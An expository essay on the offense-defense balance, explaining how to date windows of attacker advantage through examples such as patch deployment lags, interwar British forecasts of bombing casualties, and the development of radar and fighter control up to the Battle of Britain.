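# Historical windows of temporary offense dominance and how they closed

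## What a temporary advantage for the attacker is, and how to date it

The offense-defense balance, an idea from the study of war, compares the effort or money an attacker needs to succeed with what a defender needs to stop the attack. Political scientists use it to explain why conquest looks easy in some periods and hopeless in others, and writers on computer security have since applied it to break-ins and malicious software.

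Attackers occasionally gain a method that defenders cannot yet counter, and for some months or years they do a great deal of damage, or people expect them to, until defenders catch up. Bomber aircraft seemed to give attackers this advantage in the 1920s and early 1930s, before radar. Internet worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, gave it to them at times between 1988 and 2003. Senders of junk email had it from the mid-1990s until filters improved. Each of these periods is a window, which begins on the day an attack becomes practical and ends on the day most of its targets have protection against it.

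### The offense-defense balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in a 1978 article, which Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls the classic work on the topic. For Jervis, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to wait.

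Most later authors kept the question of cost and expressed the answer as a ratio. In the usual illustration, from Sean Lynn-Jones in 1995, the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in its defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out two assumptions in that definition. It implies that $6 million must be just enough against $2 million, although the ratio may change as both sides invest more. It also treats success as certain once the attacker has spent the required amount, which fits cyberattacks poorly because an intruder may succeed only partly or only some of the time.

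Their own definition starts from a function F(A, D), the degree of success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They fix a level of success S* and look for the smallest A that reaches it:

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year to protect its customer records, and a thief can expect to get half of them for $200,000. The ratio at that level of success is 5. A larger ratio means an easier attack, the reverse of Lynn-Jones's scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe also prefer "an" offense-defense balance to "the" balance, because the balance depends on the attacker's objective, the form of the conflict and who is fighting. An air force may be able to reach a city cheaply, for example, but find it ruinously expensive to make the country surrender.

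A ratio of costs leaves out what each side stands to gain. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on an article by Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, therefore compares the benefit minus the cost of offense with the benefit minus the cost of defense. By this measure, an expensive attack can be worthwhile if the gain is large enough, and a cheap one can be a waste of money if it gains too little.

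Van Evera remarks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period offense-dominant when offense is easier than usual. That loose sense suits a theory about the causes of war, but it is of little use for dating a window because "easier than usual" has no clear beginning or end. In the stricter sense, offense dominance is a state in which attacking is so much easier or cheaper than defending that defenders cannot keep their losses low.

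Jack Levy, another political scientist, tried in 1984 to classify several centuries of warfare by the balance between offense and defense, and came to doubt the whole concept. Earlier writers had used the same terms for the ease of taking territory, the character of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. An era can favor the attacker in one of these senses and the defender in another, so historians who did not say which they meant classified the same periods in opposite ways.

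The difficulty persisted after Levy's article. Van Evera holds that nuclear weapons gave the defense an overwhelming advantage after 1945, while Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, finds that the offense has generally dominated since the Second World War. Both may well be right, because Van Evera is judging whether one state can conquer another and Hammes is judging who wins conventional battles.

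Force ratios don't settle the matter either. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to break through a defended line. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on past battles, has force ratios and outcomes for 672 division-level engagements between 1904 and 1991. In 77 of them, the attacking force was smaller than the defending force but at least half its size, and the attackers won 42 percent of these. The rule may still hold, because it applies to the point of breakthrough rather than the whole engagement, and because commanders with weaker forces presumably attack only when they have surprise or some other edge. But judging the balance by the ratio alone would have given the wrong answer in dozens of battles.

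### Four dates and a harm total

There is little agreement on how to measure the offense-defense balance directly, so it is safer to date an episode by events that leave a record. Four are enough: when the attack becomes practical, when a defense exists, when the defense is widely used, and when the harm falls.

An attack becomes practical when someone can carry it out against real targets, which may be long after its invention. Hammes gives the example of the cannon, which was the key technology for defeating medieval castles. The offense recovered only after societies had developed the political and economic systems to produce and sustain cannons, so dating the change from the first cannon would put it far too early.

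A defense exists once somebody has a remedy that works under real conditions. It is in wide use when more than half of those who need it have it. The deployment lag is the time between these two dates. People tend to forget it because the invention of a remedy makes news and its later installation does not. Somebody has to pay for the remedy, distribute it, train people to use it and persuade those who see no danger. Until a defender has the remedy, they remain vulnerable even if others have it. Hammes observes that an attacker with modern weapons and concepts can remain dominant against a defender who relies on those of the previous century, as Azerbaijan showed in its war with Armenia.

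The lag between a remedy's release and its installation can make up most of the window. Suppose 100,000 computers share a weakness, and attackers learn to use it on January 1. Engineers release a remedy one month later. Owners install it at a steady rate, and half of the computers have it eight months after its release. If the window closes at that point, it has lasted nine months, and developing the remedy took one of them.

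The computers' total exposure is even more lopsided. In the month before the remedy, 100,000 unprotected computers accumulate 100,000 computer-months of exposure. The number still unprotected t months after its release is 100,000 × 2^(−t/8), which adds up to about 577,000 computer-months over the first eight months. About 85 percent of the exposure in this window therefore comes after the remedy exists. Engineers working twice as fast would have prevented 50,000 computer-months of exposure, while owners installing the remedy twice as fast would have prevented about 577,000, counting those who install it after the eight months.

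That tail also makes the threshold for "wide use" partly a matter of convention. If the threshold is half, the window in the example closes in month 9, with 50,000 computers still open to attack, whereas at 90 percent it would close around month 28. Half is more practical because adoption records are usually too coarse for anything finer, but attackers can still find many victims after a window has closed by this standard.

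Exposure is also different from harm. A slow thief needs months to work through 100,000 computers, but a fast worm may need only an afternoon, so that nearly all the damage falls on one day of the nine months. Each episode therefore also needs a total of the deaths, money, or hours of work lost between the day the attack became practical and the day the harm fell. A count of the dead from official records deserves more trust than a damage estimate from a company that sells the remedy, and an estimate scaled up from a handful of victims deserves less than either. The total also depends on whose losses count. Hammes notes that NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, did significant damage to many organizations that were not its target, and a total limited to the intended victims would miss them. Most totals leave out what defenders spent on protecting themselves, which can be the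 larger sum.

The order of the dates also helps show why harm fell. If harm falls only after the defense is in wide use, the defense is a plausible cause. If harm falls first, something else lowered it, such as the end of a war, the arrest of a gang, or attackers switching to a better method. In that last case, the window has not closed. For example, if burglars stop picking locks because they find they can telephone people and talk them into handing over their keys, lock-picking disappears from the crime figures, but the locks are as weak as before and householders are no safer.

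Something similar happened to France in 1940. It had fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line, and the successful German plan depended on the stretch that France had left uncovered. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite accounts in which cost was a significant reason for the gap. Statistics on assaults against only the fortified sector would have shown the defense succeeding.

If a window closed because defenders caught up, a smaller share of attempts should succeed, and the old method should fail if someone revives it years later against ordinary targets. If attackers abandoned the method and moved on, the number of attempts should drop instead. Records of attempts are scarcer than records of losses, so it is often unclear which happened.

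### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and worms

The same four dates apply to attacks on computers, but describing them requires a few technical terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something it should not. Most are ordinary programming mistakes. For example, a program may accept more text than it has set aside memory for, so the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next.

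An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing a reliable exploit for it are separate jobs, and writing the exploit can be harder. But once an exploit exists, other attackers can copy it with very little effort.

A patch is a change that the software's maker writes to remove the vulnerability. It protects only the computers it is installed on, and large organizations often test a patch before installing it in case it breaks something else. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the maker does not know of it and so has not written a patch.

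A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without human help. It uses one or more exploits to get into a machine, then searches from there for the next. Because every infected machine joins the search, the number of infections can double repeatedly until few unpatched machines remain within reach.

In software, a defense can exist before the attack is practical, which reverses the expected order. Attackers can compare the patched version of a program with the old one to work out what was fixed. The window then stays open only because users are slow to install the patch. The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread through a vulnerability for which a patch had been available for about six months.

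### Real and perceived windows

A perceived window is a period when people widely believe that the attacker is unstoppable, whether or not he is. Van Evera lists ten ways in which offense dominance makes war more likely, including the temptation to strike first and faster arms races. He argues that the belief alone has all ten effects, because governments act on what they think. He adds that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real."

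The First World War is his clearest example. Rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage at any point of attack, railroads brought up their reinforcements faster than invaders could advance, and the deadlock in the west lasted for years. Yet in 1913 General Joseph Joffre had wanted a larger standing army because he thought reservists would need three to four weeks to mobilize, and that the fighting would already be decided by then.

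Van Evera admits that the causes of such illusions are obscure, but he describes one mechanism that may contribute to them. Governments that fear a sudden defeat keep military information secret and plan for the worst case, since they would rather waste money than risk being fatally unprepared. Secrecy leaves only the armed forces able to judge the threat, and they tend to exaggerate it. Warnings about new weapons come largely from people with privileged information, so outsiders have trouble checking them. When Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, few of his listeners could test the claim.

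However, low losses do not prove that a fear was groundless, because frightened defenders may have built the protection that kept losses low. The fairer test is how unprotected targets fared when they were attacked.

Cyberspace shows that the two kinds of window can be hard to tell apart even while one is open. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the common view that defenders must secure vast systems while attackers need to succeed only once. The Belfer Center brief disputes this view, arguing that belief in offense dominance rests on no clear concept or measurement of the offense-defense balance. It attributes the apparent offensive advantage mainly to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management.

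Hammes's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Hammes reports that it damaged about 20 percent of the centrifuges, yet international inspectors recorded a rise in Iranian production during the same period. One elaborate act of sabotage is weak evidence about everyday theft, and Hammes grants that cyber espionage and theft clearly work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the scholarship as leaning toward offense without a consensus.

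The attackers' advantage is still real under the Belfer Center's diagnosis, because defenders who manage their systems badly suffer real losses even when a remedy exists. But the diagnosis attributes the advantage to how defenses are deployed rather than to whether they have been invented, so a shorter window would have to come from better deployment.

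## The bomber before radar, 1917 to 1934

German aeroplanes began to raid London in strength in 1917. About 128 of them reached the city in eighteen raids during 1917 and 1918, and the worst raid dropped only three tons of bombs. By the end of the war Britain kept sixteen fighter squadrons, 480 anti-aircraft guns and 706 searchlights at home. By the time the raids stopped, the defenders had brought down about one in twenty of the aircraft that came within their reach, according to *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of the country's defense. The government then dismantled almost all of these defenses, and by the end of 1920 no gun or searchlight stood ready to protect London.

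The raids were small by later standards, but they were nearly the only evidence of what bombers could do to a large city. British officials used them for the next twenty years to estimate what another war would bring.

### Fifty casualties per ton

Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of Britain's wartime social services, explains in *The Expected Attack* how British planners estimated the casualties per ton of bombs. During the First World War, German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles and caused 4,820 casualties, or sixteen per ton. Of these, 1,413 died. The rate in crowded London was far higher, at 52 per ton in the sixteen night raids and 121 in the two daylight raids. The Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's planning officers, rounded the night figure to fifty and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

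After that, forecasters only had to estimate the tonnage and multiply by fifty. Their estimates rose slowly in the 1920s and steeply once Germany began to rearm. The last column of the table applies the fifty-per-ton rule to each forecast.

| Year of forecast | Expected weight of bombs | Casualties at fifty per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London, indefinitely | 3,750 a day |
| 1924 | 100 tons on London on the first day, 75 on the second, 50 a day afterwards | 5,000 on the first day, falling to 2,500 |
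| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first weeks | 7,500 a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first | 32,200 a day, with 175,000 on the first |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight | 35,000 a day |

In 1937, the Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. It assumed that a third of this would be directed at France, leaving 1,500 tons for Britain. It then cut that figure by more than half, to 644 tons, to allow for counterattacks, fighters, guns, bad weather and forced landings. So even the officers whose figures alarmed the government did not expect every bomber to get through.

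The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, assumed in 1937 that an attack would last sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1,200,000. At fifty casualties per ton, this would take 600 tons of bombs a day. The Ministry of Health estimated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of seasoned timber a month. Outside government, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart suggested in 1939 that Britain might suffer 250,000 deaths and injuries in the first week. His figure was in line with the official one, since 700 tons a day for seven days at fifty casualties per ton comes to 245,000.

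The multiplier did not deserve this much trust, as Titmuss shows in his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The Air Staff divided the 1,088 casualties from the night raids by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war gave about 24.5 tons. Two raids accounted for over 40 percent of the casualties, and one disaster at a printing works for 123. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. Excluding those 158 people and using the larger tonnage lowers the rate to about 38 casualties per ton.

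A constant rate was also wrong in principle. As people fled, died or went to hospitals elsewhere, each further ton would fall among fewer people. But the rate was easy to remember, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it came from. They were in no position to dispute the Air Staff's figures anyway. Similarly, the committee that estimated property damage used £35,000 per ton, the average for one bad year of the earlier war, instead of £14,250, the average for the whole war.

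### The knock-out blow

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that heavy casualties from bombing would decide a war. He reasoned that because aircraft can approach from any direction, a defender protecting every city must spread his fighters thin, while the attacker can send his whole force against one place. He concluded that a country should spend its money on bombers, destroy the enemy's air force on the ground, and then bomb enemy cities until the population forces its government to give in, while the army only holds its line.

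British writers had a similar theory, the "knock-out blow", which the historian Brett Holman describes in *World police for world peace* (2009). Reacting against the bloody stalemate of the Western Front, Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves and others predicted that hundreds or thousands of bombers would strike London without warning, that civilian casualties might run into the millions, and that Britain could collapse within days or weeks. Collier writes in *Disarmament and Rearmament* that this idea rested more on speculation than on evidence that any enemy was planning such an attack.

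Stanley Baldwin gave the fear its best-known expression on November 10, 1932, in a Commons debate on disarmament. He led the largest party in the government but, as Holman notes on the blog Airminded, was not Prime Minister. In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) said that any town within reach of an airfield could be bombed within the first five minutes of the next war. "The bomber will always get through," he told the House, and he said the only defense was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy could.

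He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to divide the air into sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles, and no one could put up enough fighters to find a few aircraft in 100 cubic miles of cloud. (Hansard (1932), the official record of Parliament, has him first saying "hundreds of millions of cubic miles" and then apologizing that he was no mathematician.) If anything, his figures understated the problem. Below 20,000 feet, 100 cubic miles of air covers an area only about five miles square. Titmuss puts the built-up area of London at 750 square miles, which makes roughly 2,800 cubic miles of air up to that height.

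But the argument holds only if the defenders have to search. If a squadron knows where the bombers are, it can fly to them, and the size of the sky matters very little.

### Fifteen minutes

Collier's technical account supports Baldwin. In 1932 the defenders did not know where the bombers were until they could see or hear them. In 1918 the commander of London's air defenses could send up fighters when raiders crossed the coast and have some hope of catching them before they reached the city, but by the early 1930s bombers were twice as fast.

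A bomber seen 50 miles from London and flying at 200 miles an hour would reach the city in 15 minutes. In that time the observer had to telephone a headquarters, an officer had to choose a squadron, and the pilots had to take off and climb to 20,000 feet. If the fighters took off after five minutes and climbed for ten, a fair assumption for a good fighter of about 1932, they would reach that height just as the bomber reached London, and they would still have to find it. Against a bomber flying at 100 miles an hour, as in 1918, they would have had 15 minutes to spare.

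If finding and attacking the bomber takes another five minutes, the defenders need 20 minutes' warning, during which a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 67 miles. To protect a city 50 miles inland, they have to detect the raid 17 miles out to sea. They have to detect a faster bomber even farther out.

Sound was the defenders' best hope of detecting bombers over the sea. Engineers built acoustic mirrors, large curved concrete surfaces that focused the noise of distant engines onto a microphone. The government approved one 200 feet long at Hythe in Kent, but the experiments there were disappointing. Part of the trouble was that the noise of an aircraft 20 miles away takes about a minute and a half to arrive, by which time a bomber at 200 miles an hour has come 5 miles closer. Even a mirror that reliably detected engines at 20 miles would therefore have added only about four and a half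 minutes to the warning. Researchers also tried to detect the heat of the engines and the electrical effects of their ignition systems, without success.

Even after take-off, fighters had trouble catching bombers. Designers had put more powerful engines and more streamlined airframes into large aircraft first, so for a few years the newest bombers were about as fast as the fighters. A fighter that is 20 miles an hour faster than a bomber and starts 5 miles behind it needs 15 minutes to catch up, and in that time the bomber covers another 50 miles.

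The remaining option was to keep fighters in the air whenever an attack seemed likely. If each patrol lasted two hours and each fighter could fly two patrols a day, it would take six fighters to keep one in the air around the clock, and the 204 that the air force planned to have for home defense would keep 34 aloft. Collier thinks that such patrols would quickly have exhausted the squadrons. He concludes that Baldwin "had reason on his side", since nobody could have known that an answer would appear within a few years.

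### What the exercises showed

The Royal Air Force tested its defenses in mock wars over southern England, and the defenders did better than Baldwin's speech would suggest. In the summer of 1934 nearly 400 aeroplanes took part in one, with London as the main target. The newspaper report *Air Raid Experiments* says that the defenders intercepted 29 of 40 raids on one night and seven of nine squadrons the next day, the last of the exercise. The umpires put the attackers' losses at 33 percent on one night. *Aerial Defence*, another press account, says that the Observer Corps tracked two bomber squadrons by eye and ear for more than 100 miles.

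The attackers also had successes. Thirty-six bombers reached the Air Ministry an hour after the exercise began, and *War in the Air* describes a lone raider circling over Fleet Street for 15 minutes at one in the morning. When mist grounded the fighters, the attackers "bombed" Marble Arch unopposed. The official report admitted that a real enemy would choose misty nights. The defenders also knew that an attack was coming and roughly where, and "interception" meant only that the fighters had met the raid.

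The figures for 1935 are similar by day and much worse by night. An official communiqué, which the Dominion printed as *London Air Defence* (1935), reports that fighters intercepted seven of the eight squadrons that attacked in the early morning, but only 11 of 30 raids during the night before.

So some bombers would always get through, as Baldwin said, but many would not, and the losses would have accumulated over repeated raids. Without replacements, an air force that lost a third of its aircraft on each raid would have 13 percent left after five raids. Even at the 1918 rate of one in twenty, it would lose nearly two thirds of its aircraft in twenty raids.

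Most of the dissenters started from considerations like these. In Britain the most influential was Hugh Dowding, who went on to command the country's fighters in 1940. In the United States, Major Claire Chennault opposed the bomber enthusiasts at the Air Corps Tactical School, arguing that fighters could intercept bombers if a good network of observers told them where to go. The dissenters were a minority, but David Jordan argues in *Air Power Review* that the Royal Air Force developed its air defenses carefully throughout the interwar years, even when money was short and there was no obvious enemy.

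Believers in the knock-out blow replied that losses over twenty raids wouldn't matter if the first two or three made the enemy surrender. The dispute therefore depended on how much harm a ton of bombs would do, and the main evidence on that was the multiplier of fifty.

### Barcelona and the Chinese cities

New evidence came from Spain, where bombers still had the advantage. In March 1938 a series of raids on Barcelona, then held by the Spanish Republic, dropped 42 tons of bombs and reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. This was worse than the British assumption of fifty casualties per ton, so the officials in charge of air raid precautions raised the figure to 72.

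About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war. Barcelona had been hit by 730 tons of bombs, and each ton had killed an average of 3.5 people and injured 13.7. That is roughly 2,600 dead and 10,000 injured, a terrible toll for one city, but only 17 casualties per ton. It is unclear from the files whether all the ministries concerned saw the new rate, or how much weight anyone gave it.

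Barcelona came closest to a fair test of the forecasts because it had shelters but only weak air defenses. The forecasts also covered mental casualties, which British psychiatrists expected to outnumber physical ones by three to one. But Emilio Mira, Barcelona's professor of psychiatry, told the Ministry of Health in May 1939 that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness during the war, and that severe anxiety states were very rare.

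Bombing very probably killed more people in China than in Spain. Japanese aircraft bombed Shanghai in 1932 and, from 1937, Nanjing, Canton, Chongqing and other cities in a campaign that lasted years. The raids killed many thousands of people, though the totals are less certain than Barcelona's.

### Fear and British policy

No bomb fell on Britain in these years, so any harm the window did there came through fear, which the public shared with ministers. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial national referendum, about 9.6 million people voted to abolish military aircraft, nearly half the electorate according to *Spectre and Spectacle* (2023). British diplomats had already tried at the Geneva disarmament conference to ban or limit bombers. They failed because no one could devise a rule to stop an aggressor from bombing with aircraft that the treaty did not class as bombers, including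 airliners.

The major parties accepted Baldwin's claim but drew opposite conclusions from it. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed an air force as strong as its rivals', while Labour used it to argue that air armaments were futile. One critic thought the claim had also discouraged research. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *Air Defence*, he told the Commons that the Air Ministry had advised Baldwin to say there was no defense, and that "a mood of giving up" had followed. Hansard also records that in March 1936 Baldwin, who was Prime Minister again, assured the House that "valuable progress" had been made but would not say whether he had changed his mind.

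The effect on rearmament is easier to trace. In February 1934 a committee that included the heads of the army, navy and air force proposed spending about £71 million over five years. Roughly half was for the army, so that Britain could send a force to the Continent within a month of the outbreak of war. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half, and chose to rely on a larger air force, which they hoped would deter Germany and reassure the public. The new plan provided for 500 bombers and 336 fighters, up from the earlier target of 394 and 204, but for very few reserves. Collier writes that the Air Ministry's goods were "nearly all in the shop window". But the plan increased the number of fighters by 65 percent and the number of bombers by only 27 percent, so fear of the bomber also led Britain to strengthen its defense against it.

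By the time of the Munich agreement in September 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, fear of bombing had spread through the government. Officials had spent months discussing a request from London's police commissioner for 17,000 regular troops to control crowds fleeing the city and prevent panic at the stations. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarreled with Hitler. Harold Macmillan, then a Conservative member of Parliament and later Prime Minister, compared how people thought of air warfare in 1938 with how they thought of nuclear war in the 1950s.

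Uri Bialer's *The Shadow of the Bomber* examines how this fear influenced British politics between 1932 and 1939. The fear's effect on the decision at Munich is hard to isolate, because a small army, a strained budget and a public that dreaded another war also discouraged Britain from fighting. The army's weakness was partly a result of the choices of 1934. Collier found that in September 1939 Germany had no plan for an immediate assault on London. Its air force had concluded from the fighting in Spain that its main task was to clear the way for the army.

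### Forecast and outcome

Bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in the Second World War, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured about 150,000. The 1937 forecast had been 600,000 dead in sixty days. Titmuss makes the comparison in *Arithmetic of Stress*, using an estimate of 71,000 tons dropped on the whole country. That is about twice the tonnage the forecast implied, but it was spread over more than five years. London was expected to receive about 10,000 tons in the first fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the entire war.

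In the spring of 1939 the Air Staff estimated that Germany had 1,650 long-range bombers, but the true number when war broke out was 1,180. Its larger mistake was its estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. In the raids of 1940 and 1941, a ton of high explosive on a large city caused 15 to 20 casualties, most of them slight. The rate had been 17 in Barcelona and 16 across Britain in the First World War. The match with the First World War is partly luck, because that figure includes bombs that fell outside the cities. Still, planners would have come much closer if they had used all the raids of that war instead of a few bad nights in London.

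Officials expected a catastrophe, so they evacuated children, built shelters and trained rescue workers, and Titmuss lists these measures among the reasons for the lower casualty rate. Evacuation could work even over short distances, since the casualty rate in London's outer boroughs was about a third of the rate in the center. Losses were also lower because no one used poison gas and because of German bombing policy. According to an article on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, Hitler rejected simple terror bombing and his air force regarded attacks on residential areas as a waste.

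Better air defense explains much less of the error. Fighters guided by radar forced the Germans to give up mass daylight raids in 1940, and daylight raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids, but the Air Staff had already based its multiplier on night raids. Defenders could do little at night during the winter of 1940–41, and most of the bombers got through, as Baldwin had predicted. Even then, casualties and the collapse of morale fell far short of the forecasts.

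The planners also underestimated homelessness, because they had thought mainly about deaths and very little about houses. On average, each ton of bombs that fell on a built-up area made 80 people temporarily homeless and another 35 permanently homeless. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless for some length of time. The government had stockpiled burial forms but had not expected so many people to need somewhere to sleep.

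## Radar, fighter control and the bomber, 1935 to 1945

Baldwin assumed that fighters would have to search the sky for bombers. Within three years of his speech, British scientists had found a way to locate bombers by radio, and by 1939 Britain had built a working air defense around it. That defense beat the German bombers by day in the summer of 1940. At night the bombers faced little danger until the spring of 1941. Over Germany, the advantage shifted between bombers and defenders several times before the war ended.

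### From death rays to Chain Home

In late 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard to look for better defenses against bombers. For years inventors had claimed to have rays that could stop an engine or kill a pilot. The ministry had offered £1,000 to anyone whose ray could kill a sheep at 100 yards, but nobody won it. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, asked his assistant Arnold Wilkins to work out how much power a death ray would need, and Wilkins found that no transmitter could come close to supplying it. But Wilkins remembered a 1932 Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception, which suggested that radio might be able to detect bombers.

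A metal object reflects radio waves especially well when it is about half a wavelength long. A bomber with a 25-meter wingspan should therefore return a strong echo at a wavelength of 50 meters, which ordinary shortwave stations already used. On February 26, 1935, the team put a receiver near the BBC's shortwave transmitter at Daventry, and the signal rose and fell as a bomber flew back and forth.

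The Daventry test showed that an aircraft was nearby but not how far away. To measure distance, the team sent out short pulses and timed the echoes. Radio waves travel 186,000 miles a second, so an echo from 100 miles away returns after about 1.1 thousandths of a second. A pulsed set detected its first aircraft in June, and by the end of the year the range was 80 miles or more.

The main ideas behind radar were older than Baldwin's speech. American physicists had timed radio pulses to measure the height of the upper atmosphere in the 1920s, and in 1931 two British army engineers had built an experimental pulse detector, which the War Office ignored. So Baldwin's critic in the Commons had a point about neglected research.

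Chain Home, the network of coastal radar stations, began with five stations that covered the approaches to London and kept full-time watch from 1938. By the outbreak of war it covered most of the east and south coasts. Dowding (1946) says in his official report, *The Battle of Britain*, that the large stations stood about 30 miles apart. They could detect aircraft nearly 200 miles away in the best conditions and about 80 miles away on average, but they could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles filled that gap, although they could not measure height accurately.

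### The warning time with radar

Without radar, the defenders of a city 50 miles inland had 15 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour, and they needed 20. If radar detected the same bomber 100 miles out to sea, they had 45 minutes' warning. After 20 minutes, the bomber was still 33 miles short of the coast.

The margin in 1940 was smaller because the bombers were faster and the average radar range was 80 miles. At 250 miles an hour, a bomber detected at that range would reach the city in 31 minutes. The fighters would finish their attack just after it crossed the coast, 11 minutes before it reached the city. A five-minute delay in passing on the report would use up almost half of that margin.

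Early warning also saved aircraft because Dowding did not have to keep patrols in the air. His fighters could wait on the ground with full tanks until a raid appeared.

Early warning was of little use if fighters could not catch the bombers. In the early 1930s, a fighter 5 miles behind a bomber could need 15 minutes to catch it. A Spitfire, which could reach about 350 miles an hour, would close the same gap on a bomber flying at 250 in three minutes, while the bomber flew another 12.5 miles. The Spitfire and the Hurricane, the other new fighter, each carried eight machine guns, while older fighters usually had two.

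Britain's modern fighters and radar both arrived late. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, only a few squadrons had Hurricanes, the first Spitfires had just reached the air force, and radar covered little more than the approaches to London. If war had begun then, Britain would have been much weaker than it was two years later, although German bombers would have had to fly from Germany without fighter escort.

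### From the radar station to the pilot

Tizard saw that detecting bombers would not be enough to intercept them. At his suggestion, the air force spent seven months from the summer of 1936 testing interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, assuming that radar would give 15 minutes' warning. Ground controllers directed biplane fighters toward imaginary raiders at first, then toward airliners and light bombers.

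The first method was to calculate the meeting point with trigonometry and mechanical calculators, but the station commander lost patience with the machines and directed a perfect interception by eye. Tizard then proposed a simple rule. The controller would draw a line between the fighters and the bombers, measure the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and send the fighters off at the same angle from the other end. The two courses form an isosceles triangle, so aircraft flying at equal speeds meet at its tip, and faster fighters get there first. By the end of 1936, more than 90 percent of attempts succeeded when the bombers held a known height. The rate fell to about 60 percent when the bombers changed height, or when the fighters arrived below them and had to maneuver.

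Actual radar reports were much less accurate and complete than those assumed in the trials. A Chain Home station could usually measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile, but the bearing it gave could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, or 17 miles at a range of 80 miles. Neighboring stations often reported the same raid in different places. The stations could not tell British aircraft from German ones, and they faced the sea, so they lost a raid once it crossed the coast. In one early demonstration, Dowding was still watching the screen for the attackers when he heard them fly over the building.

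His solution, now called the Dowding system, was to send all radar reports by telephone to a single filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London. Workers there placed counters on a large map, changing the color every five minutes to show which reports were old. Other staff judged which counters belonged to the same raid and replaced them with one block showing the raid's number, size and height. Radar's accurate distances helped them, because the distances from two stations usually fixed a bomber's position far better than either station's estimate of its direction.

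Headquarters then passed the simplified picture to the four fighter groups, each responsible for one part of the country. The groups passed the relevant information to their sectors, which each controlled a few airfields. A group commander decided which squadrons should meet which raid, and a sector controller gave the pilots their course and height by radio. The controller tracked his own fighters by an automatic signal from their radio sets, which direction-finding stations on the ground could locate. Once a raid had crossed the coast, Observer Corps volunteers followed it by eye and ear and telephoned their reports into the same network. Dowding writes that they were the only means of tracking raids inland, and that without them fighters would rarely have intercepted anything there.

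Before the war, British officers considered it excellent for 30 to 50 percent of fighter sorties (flights by a single aircraft) to find the enemy. According to British wartime figures, the average rose to about 90 percent in the Battle of Britain. Even if that figure is too high, the increase was very large, and one fighter could find the enemy about as often as two or three would have before.

Germany also had good early-warning radar by 1939. On December 18 of that year, German fighters shot down 12 of 22 British bombers near Wilhelmshaven in daylight, after radar had detected the bombers far out to sea. But German fighters over England in 1940 had no control system like Dowding's, and they often flew home without meeting a British fighter.

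### The Battle of Britain

The German air force attacked Britain in strength from July 1940, hoping to weaken Fighter Command enough to make an invasion possible. Dowding dates the start of the battle to July 10, a date he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

Much of Dowding's report describes how close the defense came to being too small. The Air Staff had estimated that Britain needed 52 fighter squadrons, and when war broke out he had the equivalent of 34. He asked for 12 more, and the Air Ministry first offered two. Factories were then delivering about two Hurricanes and two Spitfires a day, while Britain lost 250 Hurricanes in ten days of fighting in France in May 1940. In February 1940, Dowding also asked for airfields, warning and communications to cover the south and west of England. He received approval on May 8, two days before Germany invaded France, and the defenses in those areas were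 "very incomplete" when the attack came. Dowding was defending his own record, but the dates and numbers fit the pattern of a remedy existing before there was enough of it.

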